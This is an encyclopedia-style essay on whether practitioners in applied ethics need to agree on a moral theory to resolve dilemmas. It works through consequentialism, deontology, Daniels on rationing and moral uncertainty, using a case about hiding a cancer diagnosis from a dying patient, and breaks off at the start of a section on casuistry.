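# Applied ethics and normative ethics: do practitioners need to agree on a moral theory to resolve concrete dilemmas?

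## What normative ethics and applied ethics are, and what the dispute is about

Normative ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies what makes actions right or wrong in general. A moral theory is a general, systematic account of what makes actions right. Applied ethics, or practical ethics, studies particular moral problems in medicine, law, research, public policy and other practices, such as whether abortion is permissible or how hospitals should share out scarce organs. These problems have to be decided by doctors, judges and members of public commissions, among others, many of whom disagree about which moral theory is true. Since about 1980, philosophers have argued over whether these people must settle that disagreement before they can resolve a case.

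The problems of applied ethics are much older than the term. Tom Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, traces the term to the 1970s, when philosophers and other academics began to address pressing problems in society and the professions. He adds that arguably no major philosopher has developed a method for the subject. By his account, the field's early successes owed more to arguments about these social and professional problems than to traditional ethical theories, and until the late 1970s virtually every book in the field was organized by topic.

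Metaethics underlies both fields. Metaethicists ask what moral thought and talk are about and how they fit in with the rest of reality. For example, they ask whether there are ethical facts and whether anyone could come to know them through reflection alone. McPherson and Plunkett, in *The nature and explanatory ambitions of Metaethics*, sort the three fields by sample questions. Applied ethicists ask whether assisted suicide is acceptable, while normative ethicists ask whether it is always permissible to promote the best outcome. On this account, both try to explain what we ought to do, but applied ethicists do so for particular clusters of situations and normative ethicists do so as generally as they can. This difference in scope does not settle which field has to come first.

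A practical question can still lead quickly to theoretical ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applied Ethics* gives the example of someone who sets out to show that mass production wrongs chickens. They may end up appealing to the chickens' rights, which means taking a side in normative ethics, and then have to defend the claim that rights exist, which looks like metaethics. But the article also leaves room for the opposite view, that people can work out and explain what is right in particular cases without a list of principles, so applied ethics could proceed without explicitly appealing to normative ethics.

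### Three theories and one request

Suppose a fully lucid woman of seventy-four goes into hospital with stomach pains. A scan shows a cancer that will kill her within months. Her children speak to the doctor before she does and ask him to tell her it is an ulcer. They say she would lose hope, and they want her last summer to be happy.

Consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if and only if it brings about at least as much overall good as any alternative. A consequentialist doctor would therefore try to predict the consequences of lying and of telling the truth. He would consider the woman's fear, the weeks she might enjoy in ignorance, the will she might never write, the chance that she guesses from the treatment or a nurse's face, and what other patients would think of doctors if they learned of the lie.

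Deontologists take duties or rights as fundamental and hold that these limit what anyone may do to bring about a better outcome. A standard example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one person for the organs. Deontologists say the surgeon may not do this, even though it would save more lives, because it would violate the victim's rights. In the case of the doctor and the dying woman, a deontologist would first consider that the doctor is about to deceive her about her own body and her own death, which a pleasant summer does not obviously make up for.

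Virtue ethicists put character first and hold that the right act is the one an ideally virtuous person would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Taxonomy of Theoretical Work in Bioethics* lists truthfulness, empathy, courage and dedication to the patient's good among the virtues of a good physician. A virtue ethicist would notice things the other two might overlook, such as whether the doctor is tempted to tell the ulcer story out of kindness or dread of the conversation, and how he would break the news if he decided to tell the patient.

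The doctor's moral theory does not by itself settle what he will decide. Utilitarians, the consequentialists for whom the good is happiness or well-being, disagree about what well-being is. If it is pleasant experience, the woman's contented ignorance is a reason to lie to her. If it is getting what one prefers, and she would prefer to know, that is a reason not to lie. Act utilitarians assess the single lie, while rule utilitarians assess the general practice of lying when families ask. In bioethics, rule utilitarians have had a strong argument, drawn from John Stuart Mill, that doctors who override patients for their own good will almost always do more harm than good, at least in the long run and as a standing policy. Two act utilitarians can also disagree about whether she will find out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* gives a similar example of two utilitarians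 who disagree about physician-assisted suicide.

Deontologists also disagree among themselves. One who thinks the duty not to lie has no exceptions will refuse the children outright. A follower of W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who listed several basic duties without ranking them in advance, has to weigh fidelity against the duty not to harm, and could conceivably side with the children.

Meanwhile, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist and an act utilitarian who expects the lie to fail might all advise the doctor to refuse the children's request and ask the woman how much she wants to know. So agreeing on a theory is neither sufficient nor necessary for agreeing on what the doctor should do.

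### The applied model and its critics

Early contributors to bioethics, the study of moral problems in medicine and the life sciences, often saw their work as a kind of deduction. John Arras, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, called this the "heroic" phase of practical ethics. John Rawls had published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, and philosophers hoped theory on that scale could also advance debate about medicine, business and law. Joseph Fletcher wrote on bioethics as a utilitarian, Alan Donagan defended informed consent on Kantian grounds, and H. Tristram Engelhardt attacked redistribution in health care from libertarian premises.

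Critics call the underlying view the applied model. The philosopher supplies a theory, the hospital supplies the facts, and the verdict follows from both. Beauchamp sets it out as a three-line argument: all acts of a certain kind are obligatory; this act is of that kind; therefore this act is obligatory. The argument fits the woman's case if we replace the obligation with a prohibition. Lying to a competent patient is wrong, telling the ulcer story is lying to a competent patient, so telling the ulcer story is wrong.

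Deduction works well enough for the bare lie. But if the children ask only that the doctor say nothing unless she asks, the rule doesn't settle whether silence is a lie, and somebody has to make it more specific before the deduction can start. Beauchamp thinks hard cases almost always require this, and that people who do it draw on expected outcomes, earlier cases and cultural expectations as much as on theory. He also objects that sometimes no rule clearly covers the facts, or several do and they conflict, and deduction cannot select the facts and rules that matter. Finally, he argues that if a norm is justified only when a higher norm covers it, the demand for justification never ends unless some norm justifies itself, and that moral philosophers are poorly placed to prove that one does.

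The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had attacked the model in 1980, in a paper called *Ethical Engineers Need Not Apply*. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* credits him with four objections. One is that medicine raises many moral problems that the theories don't answer. The later career of Norman Daniels lends this some support. He built an account of just health care on Rawls's theory, but came to admit that philosophical theory is too coarse for actual policy making and needs fair political deliberation to complete it.

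Caplan also objected that anyone using the model must treat the description of the problem as settled, when the moral issue itself may be in doubt. The children think they are asking for mercy, while the doctor may see a request to lie and a nurse may see a family that cannot face a death. A defender of theory could cite Bærøe, Ives and colleagues (2017), who hold in *On classifying the field of medical ethics* that familiarity with ethical theories and general norms partly explains why people recognise a situation as an ethical one. If so, theory is useful before any deduction begins. However, this only supports knowing theories, and someone can know several without believing any of them.

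Caplan also thought it naïve to suppose that a philosopher well trained in moral theory could walk into an intensive care unit and solve its dilemmas almost at once. And he complained that the model lets theory influence practice but not the reverse, so medical ethics can never teach the theorist anything.

These are good objections to the claim that a theory plus the facts is *enough* for a verdict. They are much weaker against the claim that a theory is *necessary*, since a theory that can't settle a case by itself may still be needed to settle it.

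Beauchamp went further in *On Eliminating the Distinction Between Applied Ethics and Ethical Theory* (1984), arguing that the distinction should be dropped. He argued that philosophers who write about medicine or business do what philosophers have always done: they analyse concepts, expose hidden presuppositions, and criticise how people defend beliefs, policies and actions. In 2003 he repeated the point and added that, in journals that publish both kinds of work, he could find no sharp line or even a gradual transition between them.

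He also shared Caplan's view that knowledge flows from cases to theory. His later chapter gives an example popular with philosophers who start from cases. Doctors once regarded withdrawing life-saving technology as impermissible killing. After many agonising cases, they and the public came to see many withdrawals as a permissible way of letting someone die, and some as simply respecting a patient's refusal of treatment. On this account, judgments about the cases changed first, and the general rules about killing and letting die followed.

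Beauchamp's evidence about method concerns philosophers, and a nurse or a judge may reason quite differently. If there is no line between the two fields, as he argues, nobody can hand finished theory down to practitioners, but it is also hard to claim that cases can be resolved without theory. Among those who gave up the applied model, casuists settle a new case by comparing it with cases they have already judged, while principlists work from a few shared principles, such as respect for autonomy, that are less general than any theory. Others still trust theory but no longer try to deduce answers from it.

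### Needed for what?

Part of the dispute comes from the word "need". Suppose the doctor, the nurse and the hospital chaplain all conclude that the woman should hear the truth if she wants it. They have reached *the same verdict* and can act on it. Whether people must share a theory to reach the same verdict is an empirical question about how groups agree, and history and surveys can help to answer it.

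Then her son asks why they have overruled the family. He wants a justification, not just to hear that they all agreed, and the dispute is over how fundamental that justification has to be. Perhaps the doctor can stop at "it is her life, and she has a right to know", if the son accepts that. Otherwise, somebody will have to explain where the right comes from and why it outweighs her peace of mind.

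A verdict can be mistaken even if everyone accepts it and has reasons for it. If the whole staff of a ward believed in lying to dying patients, their agreement would not protect those patients. So theory might be necessary to check whether an agreed verdict is right. However, *Embracing complexity*, an article on theory and cases in bioethics, argues that getting real cases right takes messy work with the particular context, and that abstract theorising offers only limited guidance for this work.

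Finally, practitioners have to decide *the next case*. A month later, another family makes the same request, but this patient has dementia and will have forgotten the conversation by evening. A colleague who opposed the first lie only because the woman was bound to discover it now has no objection. One who opposed it because lying wrongs the person lied to still objects. They agreed about the first case despite their different reasons, but those reasons now lead them to disagree. A person may consistently hold that practitioners can reach a verdict today without a common theory but will find the lack of one a problem when they try to extend that verdict to later cases.

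### The clinic, the commission and the university

How much this dispute matters depends on the setting in which it is discussed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arras distinguishes three settings that differ mainly in how much the participants need a decision.

Clinicians need to resolve dilemmas quickly. If a patient asks about her scan this afternoon, avoiding the question is also a decision. *Truth and consequences*, an article on ethics for health workers, argues that if staff have no time for extended philosophical deliberation, telling them they ought to engage in it may be false, and even unethical. Experience from hospital teaching mostly supports this. In an account for the American Humanist Association, the philosopher Howard Radest recalled that he started hospital ethics training with theory, but the facts of the cases took over and talk of theories and principles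 began to seem "a bit too precious". He also found, however, that naming the principles at work in people's responses helped get many stalled arguments moving again.

Even in the clinic, a verdict without justification is not generally thought to be enough. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities distinguishes three ways of running an ethics consultation, the meeting at which an ethicist helps staff and family with a hard case. In the first, the consultant aims only for agreement. In the second, the consultant makes the decision. The society endorses neither and prefers the third, in which the consultant clarifies the issues, helps the parties talk, and guides them towards a resolution within accepted ethical principles. This approach requires some justification but leaves open whether a moral theory has to supply it.

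A public commission has months to decide rather than the hours a doctor has, but its members must agree on a policy that will bind or affect many strangers. In 1982, Caplan reported in *Mechanics on Duty* that philosophers had taken seats on various panels, commissions and government bodies. They were usually a small minority there, among colleagues who had no training in moral theory and little prospect of agreeing on one. According to a National Academies publication on bioethics, the primary task of a public body that hosts moral debate is to orchestrate the various perspectives. Relying on a moral theory also raises an objection of principle, because citizens can fairly ask why they should live under a rule that rests on one commissioner's preference for Kant, or on an argument that only philosophers can follow. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka accordingly distinguishes taking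 morality seriously, which he thinks policy makers should do, from taking moral philosophy seriously, which he thinks can get in the way.

Nobody in a university seminar has to decide what to do. Students can discuss the woman and her children all term, and Arras allows that they may benefit from leaving more confused than they arrived. Theory suits this setting best, and disagreement about it does the least harm here. But the same people often work in more than one of these settings, and a philosopher who has sat in on consultations may return to the seminar less sure of the theory.

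## The view that practical ethics needs moral theory

People usually make moral decisions using good habits, rules of thumb and comparisons with earlier cases, as the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bioethics grants. Defenders of theory do not claim that every decision requires one, but they argue that people need a more general standard when these methods fail, either because two sound rules conflict or because a custom that everyone follows turns out to be hard to defend. They think a moral theory can supply that standard.

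Some practical problems are also theoretical. Whether scientists may destroy human embryos to obtain stem cells depends partly on the embryo's moral status, or how much it matters for its own sake, and clinical experience cannot answer that. The American philosopher James Rachels thought that most judgments in bioethics may ultimately commit people to some moral theory. If he was right, a doctor who claims to manage without a theory is relying on an unexamined one.

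### When ordinary duties conflict

The classic argument for this view comes from the Victorian utilitarian Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), he began with what he called the morality of common sense, the ordinary rules about keeping promises, telling the truth, dealing justly and looking after one's family. People treat many of these rules as equal in rank, so the rules don't settle what to do when they conflict. Breaking an appointment to pull a stranger out of a river is an easy choice, but it is much harder to say how far a man may neglect his children to care for his parents, or whether a fair wage should reward effort or meet need. In such conflicts, Sidgwick thought, people naturally call in the general happiness "as arbiter".

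He supported this by observing that when two people regard a rule as self-evident but interpret it differently, each defends his own reading by pointing to its good effects. Suppose they agree that promises bind but disagree about whether a promise made under a false impression does. If Sidgwick is right, both will soon be talking about what would happen if people generally kept or broke such promises.

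Sidgwick inferred that common sense was already "unconsciously utilitarian". He did not think people had worked out their rules by calculating happiness, and admitted that the historical evidence hardly supported that idea. He compared the move to utilitarianism to a trade's shift from trained instinct to a technical method based on science. He also saw that utilitarianism had to disagree with common sense somewhere, since a theory that always gave the ordinary answer would make no practical difference.

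*Methods of Ethics* includes a case close to that of the dying woman whose children want the doctor to call her cancer an ulcer. Most people, Sidgwick wrote, would not hesitate to lie to an invalid if this seemed the only way to hide facts that might cause a dangerous shock. He argued that once we admit a kind lie is sometimes right, we can decide when it is right only by weighing what the lie achieves against the damage that lying does to mutual trust. Medical opinion has since turned against such lies, but anyone who thinks that honesty or kindness should take priority here still needs to explain why.

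W. D. Ross later offered a way to resist Sidgwick's argument. His basic duties hold only other things being equal, so a duty can be real and still give way to a weightier one. A conflict between honesty and kindness then doesn't show that either rule is defective. Somebody only has to judge which duty is weightier in that case. But if the doctor judges that honesty is weightier and the woman's daughter judges that kindness is, Ross has little more to offer them. Sidgwick's followers regard this as a failure, while Ross's think it describes moral life accurately.

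### What a rule is for

Martha Nussbaum has defended moral theory without defending utilitarianism. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions she set for an ethical theory in a 2000 essay. A theory must give recommendations about practical problems, show how to test beliefs and rules for correctness, and systematize and extend what people already believe. It must also be explicit, fairly abstract and universalizable, meaning it applies in the same way to everyone in the same situation.

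She argues that rules such as "do not lie" work well until people disagree about what a rule covers or how much it counts, and that they then need an account of what justifies the rule. The doctor, for example, can't tell whether honesty or kindness should take priority until he knows why he has each rule. If the rule against lying rests on each person's right to run her own life, it applies with full force to the dying woman, who has a will to write and a summer to plan, and honesty should take priority. If it rests only on people's need to trust one another, a lie that nobody ever discovers may do little harm, and kindness might take priority instead.

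Nussbaum (2003), in *Literature and Ethical Theory*, adds that people need theory to guard against their own self-deception and oversights. A manager who asks for sexual favours may persuade himself that this is compatible with treating his staff equally, and a clear statement of what equal treatment requires makes that harder. Someone who believes in human dignity but has never thought about foreigners will have to think about them once she states her belief in general terms. Nussbaum also argues that ordinary thinking is already full of half-baked theories that people have picked up from economics, religion and convention. By her reasoning, a hospital that stopped consulting philosophers would still make decisions using other theories, such as those its accountants hold.

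Cueni and Queloz (2021), in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, accept that these needs are real but deny that they call for a full theory. Building on Bernard Williams, a British critic of ethical theory, they ask who has to justify what to whom. If everyone had to justify their decisions in every conceivable case, consistently and to anyone at all, they would need something like utilitarianism or Kantianism. But officials usually have to decide only the cases that come up, consistently with earlier ones, in terms that their own community understands. Even the US Supreme Court does no more than that. And a private person can see, without consulting a theory, that opposing unnecessary suffering conflicts with supporting industrial meat production.

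They also see a drawback in expecting people to be too systematic in private life, where Williams thought that people must "feel more than they can say". On this view, a hospital that writes a policy on disclosing diagnoses should publicly state the principles behind it, but a daughter deciding what to tell her mother does not have to state hers.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "theory". A short list of explicit general principles might satisfy Nussbaum's six conditions, yet Cueni and Queloz would probably not call it a theory. Their reply is convincing about self-deception, where plainly stating one commitment is often enough to expose the excuse. It is less convincing about conflicts between values, since a community may value and fully understand both honesty and kindness without having a settled view of which should take priority.

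### Consistency and custom

People who learn their rules one setting at a time may also never notice that the rules conflict. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer found an example within medicine. Doctors now give great weight to autonomy, the patient's right to make her own choices, but research ethics is more paternalistic. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve studies on human subjects, are meant to protect volunteers from "excessive" risks, and people in the field worry that payment may unduly influence the poor. So a woman may refuse a treatment that would save her life, but a board may stop her from taking a smaller risk for money. There may be a good reason for the difference, but staff who learned the two sets of rules separately are unlikely to look for it. Anyone trying to give a general account of autonomy has to look for one, because the account must cover both cases.

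The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules who knows every precedent and fits them all into one coherent scheme. Nobody can do this for the law, let alone for all of morality, and defenders of theory ask only that people try to make their views on different parts of life cohere. But consistency alone does not always show which view to change. A hospital could remove the inconsistency Wertheimer describes either by trusting research volunteers more or by trusting patients less.

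The utilitarian Peter Singer used a general principle to attack the custom of treating famine relief as charity, admirable but optional, which most of his readers considered harmless. *Leveraging a Sturdy Norm* (DeGrazia, 2023) sets out the argument. Singer starts from the principle that we ought to prevent bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything that matters morally. Most of his readers could give a considerable amount of money to people at risk of famine without such a sacrifice, so, he argues, they ought to give it.

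Singer's argument that a whole society is wrong about charity is the kind that defenders of theory hope for, but DeGrazia counts it as evidence against their view. Singer's opening principle is much narrower than utilitarianism, and people with quite different theories can accept it. DeGrazia thinks that in most good ethical arguments, the writer similarly starts with a norm that the audience already holds with confidence, adds a new idea or fact, and draws a conclusion that the audience did not expect. On his account, a person needs a firm general principle to overturn a custom, but that principle usually falls well short of a theory.

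Theory becomes harder to avoid when people ask how far Singer's principle goes. A daughter who pays for her ailing father's nursing home could perhaps save several strangers with the same money. Whether the principle requires her to do so depends on whether his comfort counts as morally important. An impartial utilitarian must count him as one person among many, while ordinary morality lets her put him first. Utilitarians often answer that everyone does better under a rule that allows people to favour their relatives. John Arras, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, found many such answers implausible and likened them to the epicycles added to save Ptolemy's account of the planets. When people use a theory to correct their customs, the same reasoning may lead them to give up a prejudice or to condemn something decent, and they still have to tell which they have done.

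### From utility to a verdict on euthanasia

Joseph Fletcher's case for euthanasia is an example of reasoning from a moral theory to a verdict. He started from act utilitarianism, taking happiness as the good and counting everyone's interests equally. According to DeGrazia, Fletcher then argued that we should permit euthanasia in medical settings because it would prevent much needless suffering, conserve scarce medical resources, and violate no rational moral rule.

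For example, a man with terminal cancer whose pain no longer responds to drugs might ask his doctor to end his life. On Fletcher's principle, his remaining weeks count in favour of doing so because they contain much suffering and very little happiness. The nurses' time and the hospital bed could help somebody else, which also counts in favour. The doctor has to weigh these benefits against the family's grief, though they will grieve soon in any case, and the chance that other patients will feel under pressure to make the same request. If the benefits are greater than these harms, the doctor should agree.

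The argument is easy to examine. A critic can dispute the estimate of suffering, perhaps because better pain relief is available, or reject the principle itself. A rule utilitarian would accept much of the argument but would also ask how a general practice of euthanasia affects trust in doctors. Many people who are not utilitarians will agree that the man's suffering matters but be disturbed that the hospital bed is among the reasons for his death.

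Fletcher's remark about moral rules is odd because a strict utilitarian does not need to show that euthanasia breaks no other rule. If the principle of utility is correct, an act that produces the most happiness is right whatever other rules it breaks. The remark makes most sense as a reply to readers who believe in a rule against killing and do not share Fletcher's theory. DeGrazia makes the general point that even someone who is confident of a theory must often persuade people who reject it, and that trying to prove the theory to them first would take a long time and probably fail.

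### No theory has won

The most common objection to relying on moral theory is that nobody knows which theory to rely on. No theory has majority support among experts or the public, and the choice affects practical conclusions. A libertarian and a consequentialist, for example, will tend to disagree about gun control. Arras remarked that practitioners would wait a very long time if they had to wait for philosophers to settle the matter.

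Rachels was more hopeful. He thought that rational people might eventually converge on an ethical theory that could serve as a basis for bioethics, and his main example was slavery, which almost every respectable theory now condemns. Another reason for hope is that the subject is young. Rachels's *What Would a Satisfactory Moral Theory Be Like?* takes as its epigraph the British philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that non-religious ethics is "the youngest and least advanced" of the sciences. The theory Rachels sketches there resembles utilitarianism, but it also gives weight to people's right to choose and to treating them as they deserve. If utilitarians and Kantians keep borrowing from one another in this way, their theories may grow closer.

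Agreement about slavery is weak evidence for this hope, though. Arras objected that it leaves us a long way from a theory that could decide about access to health care, genetic enhancement or assisted suicide. Moreover, people agree that slavery is wrong without agreeing on a theory. Utilitarians still condemn it for the misery it causes and Kantians for treating people as mere tools. Aristotle defended slavery, but few philosophers today would take seriously a theory that did. They seem to be using a firm judgment to test theories more than using a theory to reach the judgment.

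A defender can reply that disagreement does not prove that every theory is false or that nobody is entitled to believe one. A doctor who has studied the main theories carefully may reasonably think that Kant was right, but she may still be unable to work out from his theory what to do. DeGrazia imagines her in an emergency department, asking whether priority should go to the patients who arrived earliest, those in greatest need or those most likely to benefit. Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends in themselves, and never merely as means, is too abstract to settle the question.

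People who share a theory also disagree about its content. Followers of Rawls dispute what a just society should equalize, and libertarians dispute how far liberty should take priority over social equality. Defenders of theory usually reply that these disputes are narrower than disputes between theories. Two Rawlsians who disagree about whether to equalize incomes or opportunities at least agree that inequalities need a justification that the worst-off could accept. This is fair, but that agreement will not settle whether a committee should raise incomes or improve schools.

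Upton (2011), in *Moral Theory and Theorizing in Health Care Ethics*, thinks it extremely improbable that philosophers will ever produce a plausible theory that determines what to do. He proposes judging a theory instead by how far it increases our understanding of a moral problem. Many critics of theory could accept this test. Adopting it means giving up the claim that practitioners need a theory to reach a verdict.

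### Why Daniels turned to fair deliberation

Norman Daniels's change of mind about his own account of just health care is probably the best evidence that theory is too coarse for policy. Using Rawls's idea of fair equality of opportunity, he argued that health care has special moral importance because disease and disability narrow the range of lives open to a person. This is a strong reason to give everyone access to care, whatever their income. At first Daniels hoped that his account would also guide rationing.

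A health service that has to ration care might be able to afford only one of two programmes. The first would slightly improve the lives of people with a severe disability, while the second would greatly improve the lives of people who are moderately ill. Both protect opportunity. Daniels's principle gives some priority to those whose opportunities are most restricted, but it does not specify how much, so it does not determine which programme to fund. He met the same difficulty in asking how many small benefits outweigh one large benefit, and whether scarce organs should go to the patients who would gain most or everyone in need should have a fair chance of one. He concluded that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about such choices.

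He therefore added a procedure. He and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed that people who set limits on health care should publish their decisions and reasons, rely only on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant, hear appeals, and revise their decisions in the light of new evidence. Somebody should also have the power to enforce these requirements. When these conditions hold, a patient who loses out can see that the decision was not arbitrary, even if she would have decided differently.

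The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that, whichever moral theory a theorist holds, in most cases she will find several policies sufficiently just by her own standards and will have to leave the choice between them to democratic deliberation.

Theories of justice have a further weakness when, like Rawls's, they describe a perfectly just society. Rawls assumed that everyone complies with just rules, and he described a society without crime or racial discrimination. But a health minister has to choose between two modest improvements to an unjust system, and knowing what a perfectly just society looks like may not help her rank them. The costs of each reform depend partly on how many people will comply with it. People who have followed the old rules for years may also have a fair complaint if the government changes them suddenly.

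Defenders of theory have two good replies. First, Daniels supplemented his theory rather than abandoning it. The theory still rules out providing health care only to those who can pay, and he would not accept that policy even if it resulted from well-conducted deliberation. Second, the conditions he placed on deliberation need a justification, which a theory of fairness might provide.

Only utilitarians can give the other reply, which is that their theory is not coarse. If we could measure everyone's well-being, the principle of utility would rank every health programme exactly. On this view the minister has all the theory she needs and lacks only information. But an exact ranking may be hard to accept. Capping enough teeth would outweigh an operation that saves a life, and many people would take this as a reason to doubt the principle rather than to stop performing the operation. Utilitarians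 avoid Daniels's difficulty by giving definite answers to the questions on which he thought reasonable people disagree.

### Using several theories without choosing one

The complaint that no moral theory has won general acceptance matters less if people don't have to choose one. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, rather than about the facts. The doctor in the cancer case may not know whether the woman would guess the truth from her treatment, which is uncertainty about the facts. He may also not know whether a lie that makes her happier still wrongs her, and he could remain just as unsure of that even if he knew everything about how she would react.

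Philosophers such as William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have argued that people should handle this uncertainty much as they handle risk. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella considers both how likely rain is and how much she would mind getting wet. In the moral case, the place of the probability is taken by a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each theory. The place of the outcome is taken by the option's choiceworthiness, which is how good or bad a choice it is if that theory is true. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the sum of each theory's credence times the value it gives the option:

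EC(option) = (credence in theory 1 × value under theory 1) + (credence in theory 2 × value under theory 2) + …

The credences add up to 1, and the person should choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.5 in a form of utilitarianism that favours the lie because it would give the woman a happier summer, 0.4 in a deontological theory that forbids deceiving her, and 0.1 in a virtue theory on which the lie is mildly cowardly. If telling her has a value of 0 under every theory, a positive value for concealment counts in its favour and a negative value counts against it. The table gives two versions of the calculation, which differ only in the value of concealment under deontology.

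| Theory | Credence | Value of concealing, version A | Credence × value, A | Value of concealing, version B | Credence × value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.5 | +4 | +2.0 | +4 | +2.0 |
| Deontology | 0.4 | −10 | −4.0 | −4 | −1.6 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | | **−2.2** | | **+0.2** |

In version A, concealment scores −2.2 and telling scores 0, so the doctor should tell her. This holds even though lying is right according to the theory he finds most plausible, because the lie would be a serious wrong if deontology is true and would bring only a moderate benefit if utilitarianism is true.

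The method also lets people with different moral views reach the same verdict without changing those views. Suppose a nurse accepts the values in version A but has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology. For her, concealment scores −5.0, so she agrees with the doctor. If both keep virtue ethics at 0.1, either would need a credence of about 0.66 in utilitarianism before the sum favoured the lie, so a wide range of moral opinion leads to the same advice.

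### Comparing values across theories

In version B, concealment scores +0.2, so the doctor should lie. His credences and the facts are the same as before. The only change is that one value has gone from −10 to −4, which crosses the tipping point of −4.5. The verdict therefore depends on that number, and the doctor needs a reason for choosing one number over another.

The doctor may have no common unit for comparing the two theories. A utilitarian can explain +4 as twice as much happiness as +2, and a deontologist can perhaps say that this lie is twice as bad as breaking a certain promise. But neither has an evident way to say how many units of happiness matter as much as one unit of wrongful deception. Setting the value of telling the truth at 0 gives the theories a common starting point but not a common unit. Multiplying every value under deontology by 0.4 changes neither the ranking of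 the options nor the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so a deontologist could accept either set of values as a statement of her view. Yet the doctor would tell the truth under one set and lie under the other. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

Absolute prohibitions make this problem worse. If a theory forbids lying whatever the consequences, the natural value to assign to a lie is minus infinity. Then even if the doctor's credence in the theory is only 0.01, the prohibition outweighs any finite good, and he must obey a theory he is almost certain is false. If he avoids this by assigning the lie a finite value, he is no longer treating the prohibition as absolute.

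One proposal is to rescale the theories so that the values under each are equally spread out, which gives every theory the same influence per unit of credence. But when there are only two options, rescaling loses the information about how strongly each theory favours one over the other. In the doctor's case, the 0.5 credence in favour of concealing would tie with the combined 0.4 and 0.1 against it. Rescaling over a longer list of moral choices would avoid the tie, but someone would have to decide which choices belong on the list.

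Other philosophers try to avoid comparing the stakes across theories. The simplest suggestion is to follow one's favourite theory, the one with the highest credence. The doctor would conceal the truth in both versions, since he gives utilitarianism the highest credence, 0.5. He needs no common unit, but he ignores how much is at stake under the other theories. The result can also depend on how he counts theories. If he splits his 0.5 into 0.25 each for act and rule utilitarianism, deontology becomes his favourite at 0.4, and he should tell the woman the truth, even though he has only changed how he labels his beliefs. Defenders of the approach therefore have to say when two theories count as one.

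Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a moral parliament. The doctor imagines a hundred delegates, fifty for utilitarianism, forty for deontology and ten for virtue ethics, who negotiate over what he should do. Each delegate needs to know only how strongly her own theory favours each option, so nobody has to compare units across theories. A straight vote on the woman's case would end in a tie at fifty each, but the delegates can bargain. The utilitarians might give way on lying to patients if the others support them on something that affects more people's happiness, such as how the hospital spends its budget. The delegates might also look for a better option, such as asking the woman how much she wants to know, which all three groups could probably accept. That option might also have won in the doctor's original sum if he had included it. The parliament's weakness is that its decisions depend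 on the rules for bargaining and voting, and there is no agreement on what those rules should be.

Some philosophers reject this approach. Elizabeth Harman has argued that what a person ought to do does not depend on her uncertainty about morality. On this view, if deontology is true, a doctor who lies after doing the sum in version B has wronged his patient, and calculating carefully does not excuse him. Defenders of the approach can answer that he had to act on what he believed, just as he must prescribe a drug before he knows whether it will work. The analogy is imperfect, because we excuse a doctor who could not have known about a rare allergy much more readily than one who did not know that cruelty was wrong.

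Even if the approach is sound, it is hard for practitioners to use. Daniels could not get precise enough guidance on rationing from a single theory, and the doctor now needs a number from each of three. Committees have the further problem that their decision can depend on how they combine their members' views. Suppose that three members accept the values in version A. Two have credences of 0.7 in utilitarianism, 0.2 in deontology and 0.1 in virtue ethics, which give concealment a score of +0.6. The third has the nurse's credences, which give it a score of −5.0. If they vote, the committee conceals the diagnosis by two to one, but if they average their credences first, concealment scores about −1.3 and the committee tells the woman that she is dying.

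## The view that judgments about cases come first

Casuists hold that a doctor deciding whether to lie to a dying woman should start from cases in which he already knows what is right and compare this one with them. If he starts by giving each moral theory a number, he is relying on the beliefs he is least sure of. Spohn (1993), in *The Magisterium and Morality*, writes that casuistry reached maturity between 1556 and 1656. Then the French mathematician Blaise Pascal accused the Jesuits of using it to make allowances for rich and well-born sinners, and "casuistry" became an insult. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out to rehabilitate the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

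### Surer of the verdict than of the principle

Jonsen and Toulmin held that people learn right and wrong from clear examples. Even a small child can see at a glance that one act is cruel and another kind. Spohn explains that, on their account, moral principles rest on these typical cases, whereas a theorist would use the cases to illustrate principles established in some other way.

Arras (1994), in *Principles and Particularity*, gives the example of the Nazi doctors who tortured and killed Jewish prisoners to learn about hypothermia. Most people are certain this was wrong but much less certain which moral theory best explains why. As with slavery, most would sooner give up a theory than this judgment.

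Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, had already drawn a more radical conclusion after working with a US commission on research ethics whose members agreed on their recommendations but not on their reasons. He thought that the members were plainly surer of the recommendations than of the principles they offered for them, and that the principles therefore could not be adding any certainty. He suggested that such principles are less like foundations than "corridors or curtain walls" connecting a person's moral judgments to their religion, philosophy or politics.

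Suppose a hospital chaplain and a nurse agree that a dying woman should hear the truth. The chaplain says she needs to prepare her soul for death, and the nurse says she has a right to run her own life. Toulmin would say that the chaplain's principle reflects his religion more than it explains why deceiving her is wrong. On this view, the judgment does not rest on the principle, so Toulmin would presumably expect the chaplain to go on thinking that the woman should hear the truth even if he lost his faith.

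The chaplain might well do so, but people who lose their faith often change their minds about contraception or assisted suicide. Their verdicts on those questions seem to have depended on the principle. Toulmin's argument also has a gap, because a principle could explain why a verdict is right even if nobody needs the principle to be sure of the verdict. Similarly, people are surer that seven plus five is twelve than they are of the axioms from which mathematicians derive it, yet the axioms may still explain why it is true. This gap matters more to a philosopher than to a doctor who has to decide what to say the same day.

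### Working from paradigm cases

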